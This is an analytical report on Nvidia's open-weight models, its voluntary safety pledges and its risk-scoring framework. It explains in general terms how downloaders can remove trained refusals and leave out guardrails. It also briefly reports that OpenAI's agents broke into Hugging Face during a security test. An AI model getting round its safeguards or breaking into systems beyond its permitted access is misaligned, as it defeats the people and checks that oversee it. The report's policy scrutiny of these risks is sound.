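# Nvidia's AI safety commitments, trustworthy-AI policies and model documentation

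## Nvidia as a model developer, and the safety practices expected of one

Nvidia is an American company that designs computer chips, mainly the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which most AI developers train and run their models. It makes most of its money from chips, but it also trains AI models and publishes them for anyone to download. Its largest language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June 2026 and invited comparison with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the best-known "frontier" developers, meaning companies that build the most capable models of their day. Frontier developers have established a set of safety practices. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish some of what they find, and commit in advance to what they will do if the results are bad. Nvidia has adopted some of these practices. How much more it should do depends on what its models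 can do and what can happen to them after release.

Because Nvidia sells chips, it has an unusual commercial reason to give models away. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that the leading seller of AI chips benefits more from a market with many AI developers than from one with a few, and that software tuned for Nvidia's hardware adds to demand for that hardware. In announcing the Nemotron 3 family, NVIDIA (2025) gave a different but compatible reason, that developers need transparency to trust the models that automate their work. The commercial reason matters for safety because Nvidia gains more the further its models spread, whereas OpenAI sells access to its best models and so wants to keep them on servers it controls.

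### The model families and their release dates

Nvidia makes foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The company describes its models in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026). Nemotron is the language family, and its newer members also read images. Cosmos is a family of "world models", which generate and predict video of physical scenes so that developers can train and test robots and vehicles in simulation. Alpamayo is for vehicles. The compact Alpamayo 2 Edge runs on a computer inside the car, interprets the scene around it and plans its motion. GR00T 2 is for robots, and Nvidia says it learns dexterous skills from human demonstrations and transfers them between robot bodies. Both Alpamayo 2 Edge and GR00T 2 build on Cosmos, and Nvidia calls this area of robot and vehicle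 models physical AI. There are also models for biology (BioNeMo), business tables (Kumo) and running quantum computers (Ising).

Nemotron matters most for questions about frontier safety because it is Nvidia's general-purpose model family. Its releases come quickly, and their names are easier to understand alongside each model's total and active parameter counts. Parameters are the values a model learns in training. The larger Nemotron models are "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of many sub-networks, so only a fraction of the parameters is active at a time. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation each token requires.

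- 15 December 2025: Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, up to 3 billion of them active. NVIDIA announced the Super and Ultra sizes on the same day.
- 11 March 2026: Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia had announced at roughly 100 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, scored it 12 points above Nano on its general index.
- 4 June 2026: Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters and 55 billion active, as the model's page from NVIDIA (2026) records.
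- 11 August 2026: Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model again, with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, according to NVIDIA (2026).
- 15 October 2026: Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 120 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with 74 billion and 9 billion active. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*, reported that a much smaller Bolt E4B, meant for cars, wearables and household devices, would follow later that month. Its weights are now public.

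Nvidia is due to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8-billion-parameter model that sorts requests and routes them to the right tool, in mid-December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nemotron 4 Super, the first of a new generation, is due in early 2027, and Nvidia plans Ultra and Lightning versions after it.

### What developers of such models usually do

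The practices apply throughout a model's life. Before a model is released, staff or hired outsiders try to make it produce something it should not, in order to find its failures. This is called red teaming, a term from military exercises, and it can cover almost any failure, from insults to leaked personal data.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are narrower and test whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, usually through cyberattacks or CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. An evaluator might ask the model how to troubleshoot a failed virology experiment, or place it in a simulated computer network and see how far it can break in. The result means little on its own, so careful evaluators measure the difference the model makes by comparing people who have it with people who have only a search engine and textbooks.

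A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer explains how it will respond to test results. It lists the severe risks the developer worries about, the level of capability at which each becomes serious, and the protections that must be in place before the developer releases a model at that level. Without a framework, a company that gets a bad result a week before launch has to decide what the result should mean while under time and financial pressure. Nvidia's framework is its Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

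The developer publishes a model card with the finished model, describing its intended use, training data, test results and limitations. Companies that want to use the model often read no other safety document.

Finally, guardrails are checks around a running model that block or change its inputs, outputs or actions. They are separate from the model's weights (its parameters, stored as files), unlike refusals of harmful requests, which developers train into the weights. Most companies that serve a model to the public use both.

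### Why open weights change the problem

These safety practices developed mainly around closed models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it text and get text back. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten guardrails quickly, or withdraw the model.

Nvidia's models have open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify them. Nvidia cannot recall those copies. For example, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF* is a copy of Bolt E4B that Unsloth, another company, converted to a different file format and published under its own name, with instructions for running it on an ordinary computer. If Nvidia found a serious flaw in the original and deleted it, Unsloth's version and any private copies would remain.

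Whoever runs the model also decides which protections it keeps. A user who does not want guardrails need not install them. Removing trained refusals takes a little more work, but they are stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, and further training can weaken or erase them. Nvidia could hardly prevent this, because the models are meant to be trained further, and the procedure that teaches a model an insurer's paperwork can also teach it to stop refusing. Nvidia's model card for Lightning presents the full-precision version as a starting point for customers who want to retrain it on their own data.

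The hardware this takes depends on the model. Ultra needs at least four of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs or eight of the older H100s, which a company or university laboratory could afford but most individuals could not. A compressed version of Lightning runs on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card. Renting GPUs by the hour makes Ultra more affordable, so the price of the hardware is a weak safeguard.

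The developer has to rely almost entirely on tests done before release, because it cannot act on what it learns afterward. To assess the risk from a determined attacker, the evaluator should test a version with the refusals already removed rather than the model as shipped. Even that test can underestimate the danger, since better tools and methods for drawing out a model's capabilities keep appearing after its release.

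Openness also has benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open model behind its own firewall without sending its data to another company, as Dotson points out about Super VL. Outside researchers can also examine the model directly. Nvidia goes further than most by publishing much of its training data and its training recipes along with the weights, so others can check claims that they would have to take on trust with a closed model.

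### Where Nemotron 3 Ultra stands

An irrevocable release matters more when the model is more capable. On the day Ultra came out, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave it 47.7 on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work. Artificial Analysis had tested the model before release in partnership with Nvidia. Ultra was the highest-scoring American open-weight model, well ahead of the next, Google's Gemma 4 31B, at 39.2. The best Chinese open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 53.9. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led the closed models with 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*.

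Six months later, Ultra's score is 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. This places it in the bottom quartile of open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters, whose median score is 24. The score is lower because Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the old tests with harder ones, not because the model has become worse, so the 12 is not comparable with the earlier 47.7. For example, Ultra solves 53.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, but 0.5% of those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten* lists the nine tests in the current version.

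Ultra's standing among other models has also slipped, and that decline is real. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, a score of 20. In December, MiniCPM5, a Chinese model with 15 billion parameters to Ultra's 550 billion, scored 11. The top open-weight models are all Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first, followed by Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The best closed models are even further ahead. On the September version of Artificial Analysis' index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, while GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-strongest open model, scored 42.

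Ultra still does well on speed, taking an average of 4.7 minutes per task in the index, against a median of 14.2 for comparable models. It is no longer clearly Nvidia's best model, since the company describes the newer Super VL as comparable to its largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size.

Ultra was close to the best open models in June 2026 but was well behind them by December, and it never matched the best closed models. These results make it less likely that Ultra could give an attacker help unavailable elsewhere, but they don't rule it out. None of the nine tests directly measures help with weapons or with breaking into computers, and a model that is mediocre at office work can still know a good deal of virology.

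### Toolmaker or frontier developer

One way to see Nvidia is as a toolmaker that supplies a component, while the companies that build products from it answer for how people use those products. Nvidia's own documents tend to support this view. The card for Nvidia's Ultra model states that building the model into a system "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data" before deployment. This makes some sense, because a children's tutor and a tool for fraud investigators can go wrong in quite different ways, and only the company that builds each one knows which matter. On this view, Nvidia's job is to describe the component honestly and supply good tools for checking it. The latest is Model Risk Bench, a framework for companies to assess the security, bias and data-protection risks of the models they deploy, which is due in mid-December 2026, according to Hintze in *KI-Agenten auf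 Speed*.

The rankings also support the toolmaker view. Someone who wants dangerous help from an open model can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding Ultra would protect few people. In the March 2025 text of its Frontier AI Risk Assessment, NVIDIA said more simply that frontier models were "not currently under development" at the company.

Nvidia can also be seen as a frontier developer like any other. It chooses the training data, runs the training and decides when to release its models. In 2023 it joined a White House pledge on AI safety alongside companies whose whole business is models. Its description of itself has also changed since March 2025. Nvidia calls Ultra "frontier-scale" in the model card, and in its December announcement it promises "frontier accuracy" from Nemotron 4 Super. These marketing phrases may refer only to size and benchmark scores, so they prove little about how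 dangerous the models are, but they make it harder to argue that frontier safety practices apply only to other companies.

A better argument for this view, which does not depend on labels, is that passing responsibility to customers works only for customers who accept it. A bank will test its chatbot, but someone who downloads the weights to misuse them will test nothing and has no supervisor. For that user, Nvidia is the last party able to ask whether the model should be released at all. The point about better models elsewhere is also weaker than it looks, because every open developer except the very best can make it, and because it rests on general rankings, which are a poor guide to performance in specialised fields. Nvidia is active in some of the fields where misuse would matter most. In November 2026 it introduced Nemotron for Science, which combines applications of Super VL with an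 open chemistry dataset and recipes for further training, and its BioNeMo family includes a model that designs proteins.

The toolmaker view seems right about ordinary failures such as a biased answer or a leaked record, because these depend on the product and the company deploying it can find and fix them. It is much less convincing about severe misuse, where someone can download a model and cause harm without any responsible customer being involved. Full model cards and good free tools would be enough to show that Nvidia is a careful toolmaker. To show that it is a careful frontier developer, Nvidia would also need to have tested its models for dangerous capabilities with the refusals removed, and to have decided beforehand what result would stop a release.

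## The 2023 White House commitments and Nvidia's later pledges

In 2023, Nvidia signed the Biden administration's eight voluntary commitments on how companies develop, test and release generative AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, and Nvidia signed on 12 September with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in its fact sheet that day, meaning that binding rules would follow.

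### What Dally told the Senate

On the same day, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, testified before a Senate subcommittee that was considering AI legislation. In his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), he called the White House commitments "a solid start" and said Nvidia understood frontier models to be "gigantic-scale models that vastly exceed the capabilities of anything we have today". He excluded ChatGPT and Llama because millions of users had already explored what they could do. He said frontier models might have unexpected abilities that were hard to detect, so developers should not release them until they were safe and reliable.

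Under this definition, a frontier model is always a future model, so a company that trails the leaders never builds one, however capable its own models become.

Dally said Nvidia had "established an internal model risk management guidance" for assessing and managing the risks of AI models, and had released NeMo Guardrails, free software for controlling the output of language-model applications. He did not say in his written or opening statement what tests the guidance required or what result would stop a release.

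Dally wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", but told the senators only that they "could be", according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Both versions concern licences for uses of AI, such as medicine or lending, rather than for models. Finkle went a little further in Nvidia's own account of the day, *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, and reported Dally as suggesting that regulators had a natural role in checking exceptionally large new models.

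Dally had called uncontrollable AI science fiction, and the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked how to keep it from becoming real. Dally answered that a model can do harm only through whatever people connect to its output, so a human should stand between the model and those systems wherever the harm could be grievous. This is sensible advice for an operator such as a power company, but it offers less protection with open weights, because whoever downloads the model decides what to connect it to and whether a human checks anything.

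### The eight commitments, applied to open weights

Nvidia endorsed the September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The text has no separate rules for open models, and several of its commitments mean something different for a company that releases its model weights publicly.

1. Red-team models before major public releases, with help from independent experts. The areas to cover include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. An open developer has to finish this work before release. The White House did not ask for tests with the refusals removed.

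2. Share information with companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Nvidia can gather some of this from the trial versions it hosts on its own website, where it can record use and limit requests, as Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, note. It cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so it depends on researchers and customers to report what they find there.

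3. Protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff. For an open model this promise ends on release day. It still matters until then, since a thief could spread the model while Nvidia was testing it and might yet decide to hold it back. The White House fact sheet adds that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". That phrase bears more directly on an open developer than the rest of the commitment, because it applies to the decision to publish.

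4. Reward outsiders who find flaws, through prizes, contests or an existing bug bounty programme. Open weights make flaws easier to find, since a researcher needs no account and no permission. They also make flaws harder to fix, since the faulty copies stay in use.

5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks, and offer a tool that detects them. Text is exempt, so this concerns the Cosmos video models more than Nemotron. If separate software adds the watermark, a user who runs the model can simply leave that software out. At the hearing Dally also recommended the reverse method, in which cameras and recorders sign authentic recordings. Signing helps even against forgeries from an unmarked open model, but it depends on the companies that make the cameras.

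6. Publish a report with each significant new model. The report should cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where publication is responsible, as well as limitations, effects on fairness and the results of adversarial testing. This commitment is the easiest for outsiders to check. It also matters more for open models, whose users often have little else to go on.

7. Do research on bias, privacy and other risks to society, and give trust and safety teams real authority. Nvidia's practice of publishing weights and training data helps here.

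8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and support education about AI. Open release calls for nothing extra, and a company that sells AI hardware has good commercial reasons to do these things anyway.

Nvidia's text is slightly looser than *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document that the first seven companies signed. In July, those companies promised to give significant attention to every listed danger when red-teaming. In September, the White House added "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" and a sentence recognising that companies' responsibilities depend on their role. Nvidia could cite both additions in support of the toolmaker view. Under them, it could skip testing a warehouse camera model for help with nerve agents, but not Nemotron, a general-purpose model whose users choose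 the use case.

### Which models are in scope

The September text also changed which models the commitments cover, and this matters far more to Nvidia. Where the commitments mention particular models, the July text covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models they must surpass. As the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out at the time, this left out every new model that was only as good as GPT-4. Most of the September signers would have promised very little on those terms. The September text instead covers each signer's models that are "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by ...".

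Nvidia therefore has to compare a new model with its own earlier ones, not with competitors' models. Nemotron 3 Ultra was well below the industry frontier when it came out, and a stronger Chinese model was available to download. But it was Nvidia's most capable language model, so the September text covered it. The promises to red-team it internally and externally and to publish the results applied in full.

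The word "current" is ambiguous, since the bar could stay at its September 2023 level or rise with each new model. Nearly every language model Nvidia releases today is in scope if the bar is fixed, but only a new best model is if it rises. Ultra qualifies on both readings, and so will Nemotron 4 Super if it improves on everything before it. The small Lightning model, which followed Ultra by two months, probably qualifies only if the bar is fixed. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is a harder case because Nvidia describes it as comparable to its largest reasoning models. The White House named no benchmark for deciding which of two models is "overall more powerful", so Nvidia has to judge that for itself.

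The September wording does not suit specialised models well. A BioNeMo model that designs proteins is not more powerful overall than Ultra, though it may be more useful to someone working on a toxin. The July text set a separate threshold for image generators, DALL-E 2, which the September text dropped. Read literally, the September text might then exclude every Cosmos model from the watermarking promise, since a video generator is hardly more powerful "overall" than a large language model. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this, and it would be more reasonable to compare each model with Nvidia's previous best of the same kind.

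### The Consortium and the Seoul summit

In early 2024, Nvidia joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, set up the consortium to develop shared methods for testing AI, and more than 200 organisations took part. Nvidia said in *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* that it planned to contribute computing resources, its experience with risk management and model transparency, and its open-source tools for safety, red teaming and security. Membership fits Nvidia's 2023 promise to join a forum for common standards, but the announcement does not commit the company to testing its own models in any particular way.

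The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding. The British and South Korean governments announced them with 16 companies at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nvidia joined almost nine months later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025 that added new organisations, and MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

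Signers had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris, which opened three days after Nvidia's name appeared. The policy archive AGORA (2024) reproduces the full text. In the framework a company must explain:

- the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, how it chose them, and examples of situations that would cross them;
- how it will assess its models before release, taking account of foreseeable misuse and of how well its protections work;
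- what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or releasing the model at all;
- how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in the process.

These terms are strict for a developer of open models. A company must count only the protections that work, so Nvidia would have to show that the risk stays tolerable even without the refusals trained into its models.

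Nvidia responded with its Frontier AI Risk Assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted it among twelve published frontier policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found that it contains conditions for halting development, but did not list it among the nine policies with capability thresholds or the nine with conditions for halting a release. By METR's count, Nvidia published the document it had promised but left out some of the main contents.

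The Seoul commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the signers define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Simkin and colleagues use nearly the same words in Nvidia's framework but omit "match", defining a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". In August 2025 they still reported none in development at Nvidia. Omitting "match" excludes a model that only equals the most advanced ones, but this hardly matters for Ultra, which did not match the best closed models. Nvidia can plausibly argue that the Seoul commitments have never applied to a Nemotron model, but it cannot argue the same about the vaguer 2023 commitments, whose scope depends on Nvidia's own best model.

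### The 2026 Joint Commitment

At the end of September 2026, Nvidia signed another White House pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, this time with President Trump. The other signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Duball sets out its main points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended). They will give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into systems. Outside parties will evaluate the arrangements, and an independent board-level committee will review internal progress reports.

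Duball traces the push for this pledge to July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. The incident fits poorly with Dally's assurance to the Senate in 2023 that an AI "resides exactly where we put it". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still optimistic after the meeting and told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

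The Joint Commitment deals mainly with what happens inside a company. For a closed developer, that includes the servers on which customers use its models. For Nvidia, it covers the period before release and whatever the company runs itself, so an outside audit would be most useful before Nvidia releases the weights. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the pledge as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One such question is whether Nvidia now accepts that it develops frontier models. The company may have signed as the industry's main chip supplier, but it accepted the responsibilities of a developer.

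Two months earlier, Nvidia and 24 other companies had signed a public letter on open weights. Huang shared the letter and argued that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026). The letter is a policy position rather than a safety pledge.

### Legal force

None of these pledges carries a penalty or legally requires Nvidia to report whether it has complied. Signers' promises to publish information, such as test results in 2023 or a framework at Seoul, are also voluntary. Trump called the 2026 pledge "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

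The 2023 commitments nevertheless remain in place. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies had made their promises separately, before the order existed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the rescission did not undo them. The signers said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No federal law does this yet, and the text doesn't specify whether a state law such as California's would count. The Joint Commitment is not a regulation, so it does not end the 2023 commitments.

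Wang and colleagues see the lack of monitoring as the main flaw in the design of the 2023 commitments. They had to rely on what companies had published by the end of 2024, and they gave Nvidia and ten other companies 0% for protecting unreleased weights. That score means they found no public evidence of the protections, not that Nvidia's security was poor, and companies have some reason to keep such details private. They recommend that signers of future pledges publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each promise.

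Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who testified beside Dally in 2023, objected more broadly that companies find it easy to commit to ethical principles but have no incentive "to leave money on the table for the good of society", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record. Most of what Nvidia promised in 2023 costs it little. But if a test went badly shortly before a major Nemotron release, keeping the promise might mean giving up the hardware sales that a popular open model brings.

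## Nvidia's trustworthy-AI principles and its risk assessment

Nvidia organises its internal work on AI risk around four principles, which it presents as in line with the 2023 White House commitments. Slightly shortened from NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI*, they are:

- Privacy: AI should comply with privacy law and meet society's norms for personal data.
- Safety and security: AI systems should perform as intended and avoid unintended harm and malicious threats.
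- Transparency: people should be able to understand the technology, including, in non-technical language, how a system arrived at its output.
- Nondiscrimination: developers should minimise bias and give all groups an equal opportunity to benefit.

The principles are aims, and none comes with a test of whether a model meets it. Transparency is the most ambitious, since nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrived at a particular answer. NVIDIA's *What Is Trustworthy AI?* gives more modest examples of transparency, such as publishing accuracy benchmarks or a description of the training data. The safety and security principle covers both a robot arm that misjudges a distance and a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, but it includes no method for ranking these risks.

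Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) also sets terms for users. It prohibits illegal surveillance and other illegal uses, and encourages customers to reduce bias and tell people about a product's limitations. These terms give Nvidia grounds to act against a company that breaks them, but they will do little to deter an anonymous attacker.

Nvidia ranks risks in its Frontier AI Risk Assessment, by Simkin and colleagues, all at Nvidia. The latest version took effect in August 2025. Nvidia promises to review it regularly but sets no interval, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all promise a review at least once a year, according to METR. In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft issued guidance on the risks of open-weight models, which Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes as a taxonomy with matching tests. That guidance is for businesses that deploy such models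 and does not replace the 2025 document as Nvidia's framework for its own models.

### Stage one: a score from 1 to 5

The first stage, the Preliminary Risk Assessment, happens while a team is designing a product. The team scores the product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three scores becomes the product's "model risk" (MR) score, which determines who must approve the product. In the autonomy column, "agent" means a program that takes actions as well as answering questions.

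| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, translation | Responds to requests only | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
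| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document protections, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, approved by the business unit's leader |
| MR5 | None listed | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee |

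Simkin and colleagues illustrate the scoring with software that recognises objects on camera. If a shop uses it to monitor stock under human supervision, the risk is relatively low. If a hospital uses it to detect surgical instruments, the use column raises the score to 3, because a mistake could injure a patient. If the shop's version acts entirely on its own, the autonomy column raises the score to 5.

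Taking the highest score is a sensible precaution, because a harmless use does not make a dangerous capability safe. However, the table ranks some products oddly. It puts the fully autonomous shop camera in the same category as a frontier model. A BioNeMo model that designs proteins for medicine scores only 3 for both molecule discovery and healthcare, so neither a business leader nor a committee has to approve it. Yet the same document lists chemical and biological weapons among the worst hazards of advanced AI. The table's lists are not exhaustive, so a cautious team could score the protein model higher, but it is not required to.

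General-purpose language models are harder to score. A model with "no intended industry" gets the lowest score for use, although it could be used in any industry. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who runs an open-weight model on a network cut off from the internet. Nvidia would give a model built for that agency at least a 4, but it could give the same model a 1 for use if it released the model to everyone.

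The score for a Nemotron model therefore depends mainly on whether Nvidia considers the model's many capabilities "distinct" or "undefined". The document does not explain how to decide. "Undefined" seems the better description of a model that customers can adapt to almost any task. The choice matters because a business unit's leader, who has an interest in releasing products on time, can approve an MR4 model alone, while MR5 involves people from outside the unit.

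Ordinary protections do not lower the MR score. The part of a self-driving car that interprets its surroundings stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly and has a backup. Nvidia makes an exception for restricted uses, letting a team treat an MR5 model as MR4 after testing it under well-defined conditions and technically confining it to those conditions. This may work for software locked inside a machine, but not for downloadable weights, because whoever has the weights can remove the confinement.

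The score can also rise. If a product moves from transport to defence, it goes from MR3 to MR4 and needs a business leader's approval before the new version is released. A customer can move an open model from transport to defence without telling Nvidia.

### Stage two: scoring each hazard

The Detailed Risk Assessment has five parts. A team specifies the use, identifies hazards, estimates the risk of each, chooses protections, and evaluates the risk that remains. The team repeats the assessment if the product changes significantly or a serious hazard occurs. The results go into the model card.

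The team specifies the use by describing the conditions in which the product should work, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a camera model, these include what its surroundings look like. The description helps the team choose test data and notice conditions the data leave out. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models are difficult to assess because their domain is open-ended.

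Teams identify hazards using an internal repository that Nvidia compiled from public incident databases, market data and consultation. This approach suits products with a known use. For frontier models, Nvidia says it will also look for "speculative risks" by testing the models against extreme but plausible scenarios.

The team then scores each hazard with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

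| Term | Lowest value | Middle values | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability: 1 | Low: 2; medium: 3 | High probability: 4 |
| Duration | Transient: 0.5 | Intermittent: 1 | Permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual: 0.5 | Rapid: 1 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable: 0.5 | Hard to detect: 1 | Latent fault: 2 |
| Predictability | Localized: 0.5 | Uniform: 1 | Random: 2 |

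The first bracket stands for severity and the second for how hard the hazard is to observe. The score ranges from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

Under this scoring, a shopping assistant that often invents discount codes can rank as a greater risk than a model that might help someone release a deadly pathogen. In this made-up example, the discount-code problem is frequent (4), intermittent (1), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and uniform (1), so it scores 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The pathogen hazard is very unlikely (1), so even with the worst value for everything else it scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, the most any very unlikely hazard can score.

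The fault lies in the measure of severity, which covers how long a harm lasts and how fast it arrives but not how many people it affects. One death and a million deaths are equally permanent, so the measure of duration can't distinguish them. The closest the table comes to measuring scale is the word "localized", which it classifies as a kind of predictability. The probability scale doesn't cause the problem, because real probabilities can differ by a factor of a million, and compressing them into a scale from 1 to 4 gives rare hazards more weight.

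Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score for a single risk provides little insight, and that comparing risks across models and principles is far more valuable. That is a reasonable way to use rough numbers, but it doesn't answer the objection, because here the scores put the risks in the wrong order. Engineers using them to decide which hazard to work on first would start with the discount codes. A committee reviewing an MR5 model could correct the order, since it doesn't have to follow the scores, but most products never reach the committee.

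### The disinformation example

The document contains one example of a hazard before and after protections, in which an attacker writes prompts that make a model produce disinformation. The initial risk is 49. Three controls reduce it to 5 by blocking toxic prompts, limiting how many requests a user can make, and adding an invisible watermark to the output.

The formula cannot produce 49, because 49 is 7 × 7 and no combination of the values in the table has a factor of seven. The closest possible score is 48, and the next one up is 64. The error does no harm by itself, since Nvidia offers the example as a template, but it suggests that nobody used the formula to calculate the number.

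Starting from 48 instead, the three controls can bring the score down to exactly 5:

| Term | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 | 1 | Block toxic prompts |
| Duration | 2 | 2 | None |
| Speed of onset | 2 | 0.5 | Limit requests |
| Detectability | 2 | 1 | Invisible watermark |
| Predictability | 1 | 1 | None |
| Score | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 | 1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5 | |

One other set of values works, and it also requires frequency to fall from 4 to 1. The prompt filter therefore has to turn a highly probable hazard into a very improbable one. The filter alone would reduce the score from 48 to 12, while the request limit alone would reduce it to 30 and the watermark alone to 32. The example includes no test results to show that a filter can make the hazard that improbable when attackers keep rewording their prompts.

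All three controls can work on a server that Nvidia runs. Once someone downloads the weights, none of them is sure to survive:

- The prompt filter is separate software, which the user can leave out.
- The request limit belongs to Nvidia's server. On their own hardware, users can make as many requests as it can handle.
- The watermark has the same weakness as the filter if separate software adds it. A developer could try to train it into the weights, but further training might weaken it.

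For an attacker who has the weights, the risk score returns to 48, or to 32 in the unlikely event that the watermark survives. The residual score of 5 therefore applies to companies that install all three controls, but not to the attackers who are the source of the hazard.

Simkin and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" in a downloadable model, and that a team must consider how it will distribute the product. METR says more directly that such protections work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

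Some other measures in Nvidia's document suit open models better. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Nobody can recover knowledge a model never learned by removing its refusals, although an attacker with the right data could teach it afterwards. Another is to give a small group access first and expand it gradually as Nvidia learns about the risks. Nvidia could do this on its own servers before it publishes the weights, while it can still decide not to release them. Its proposed last resort, removing a model from the market, would do little about copies that people already have.

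### What Nvidia counts as a frontier model

Nvidia says it has no frontier models in development, but few models could meet its definition, which requires a general-purpose model to exceed the most advanced models in existence. If two companies finish equally capable models a week apart, only the first model counts as frontier, although the second could help an attacker just as much. A model under development can also stop qualifying if a competitor finishes a better one. Strictly read, "in existence" includes other companies' unreleased models, so Nvidia might be unable to tell whether its own model exceeded them.

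A relative definition has a reasonable basis, since a model adds little danger if attackers can already get a better one. But the most advanced models are closed, so an open model that only matches last year's best closed model could still add danger by giving attackers the same abilities without anyone monitoring their use. It is more useful to compare an open developer's model with other open models. Nemotron 3 Ultra also fell short of the best open models when it was released, but by a smaller margin.

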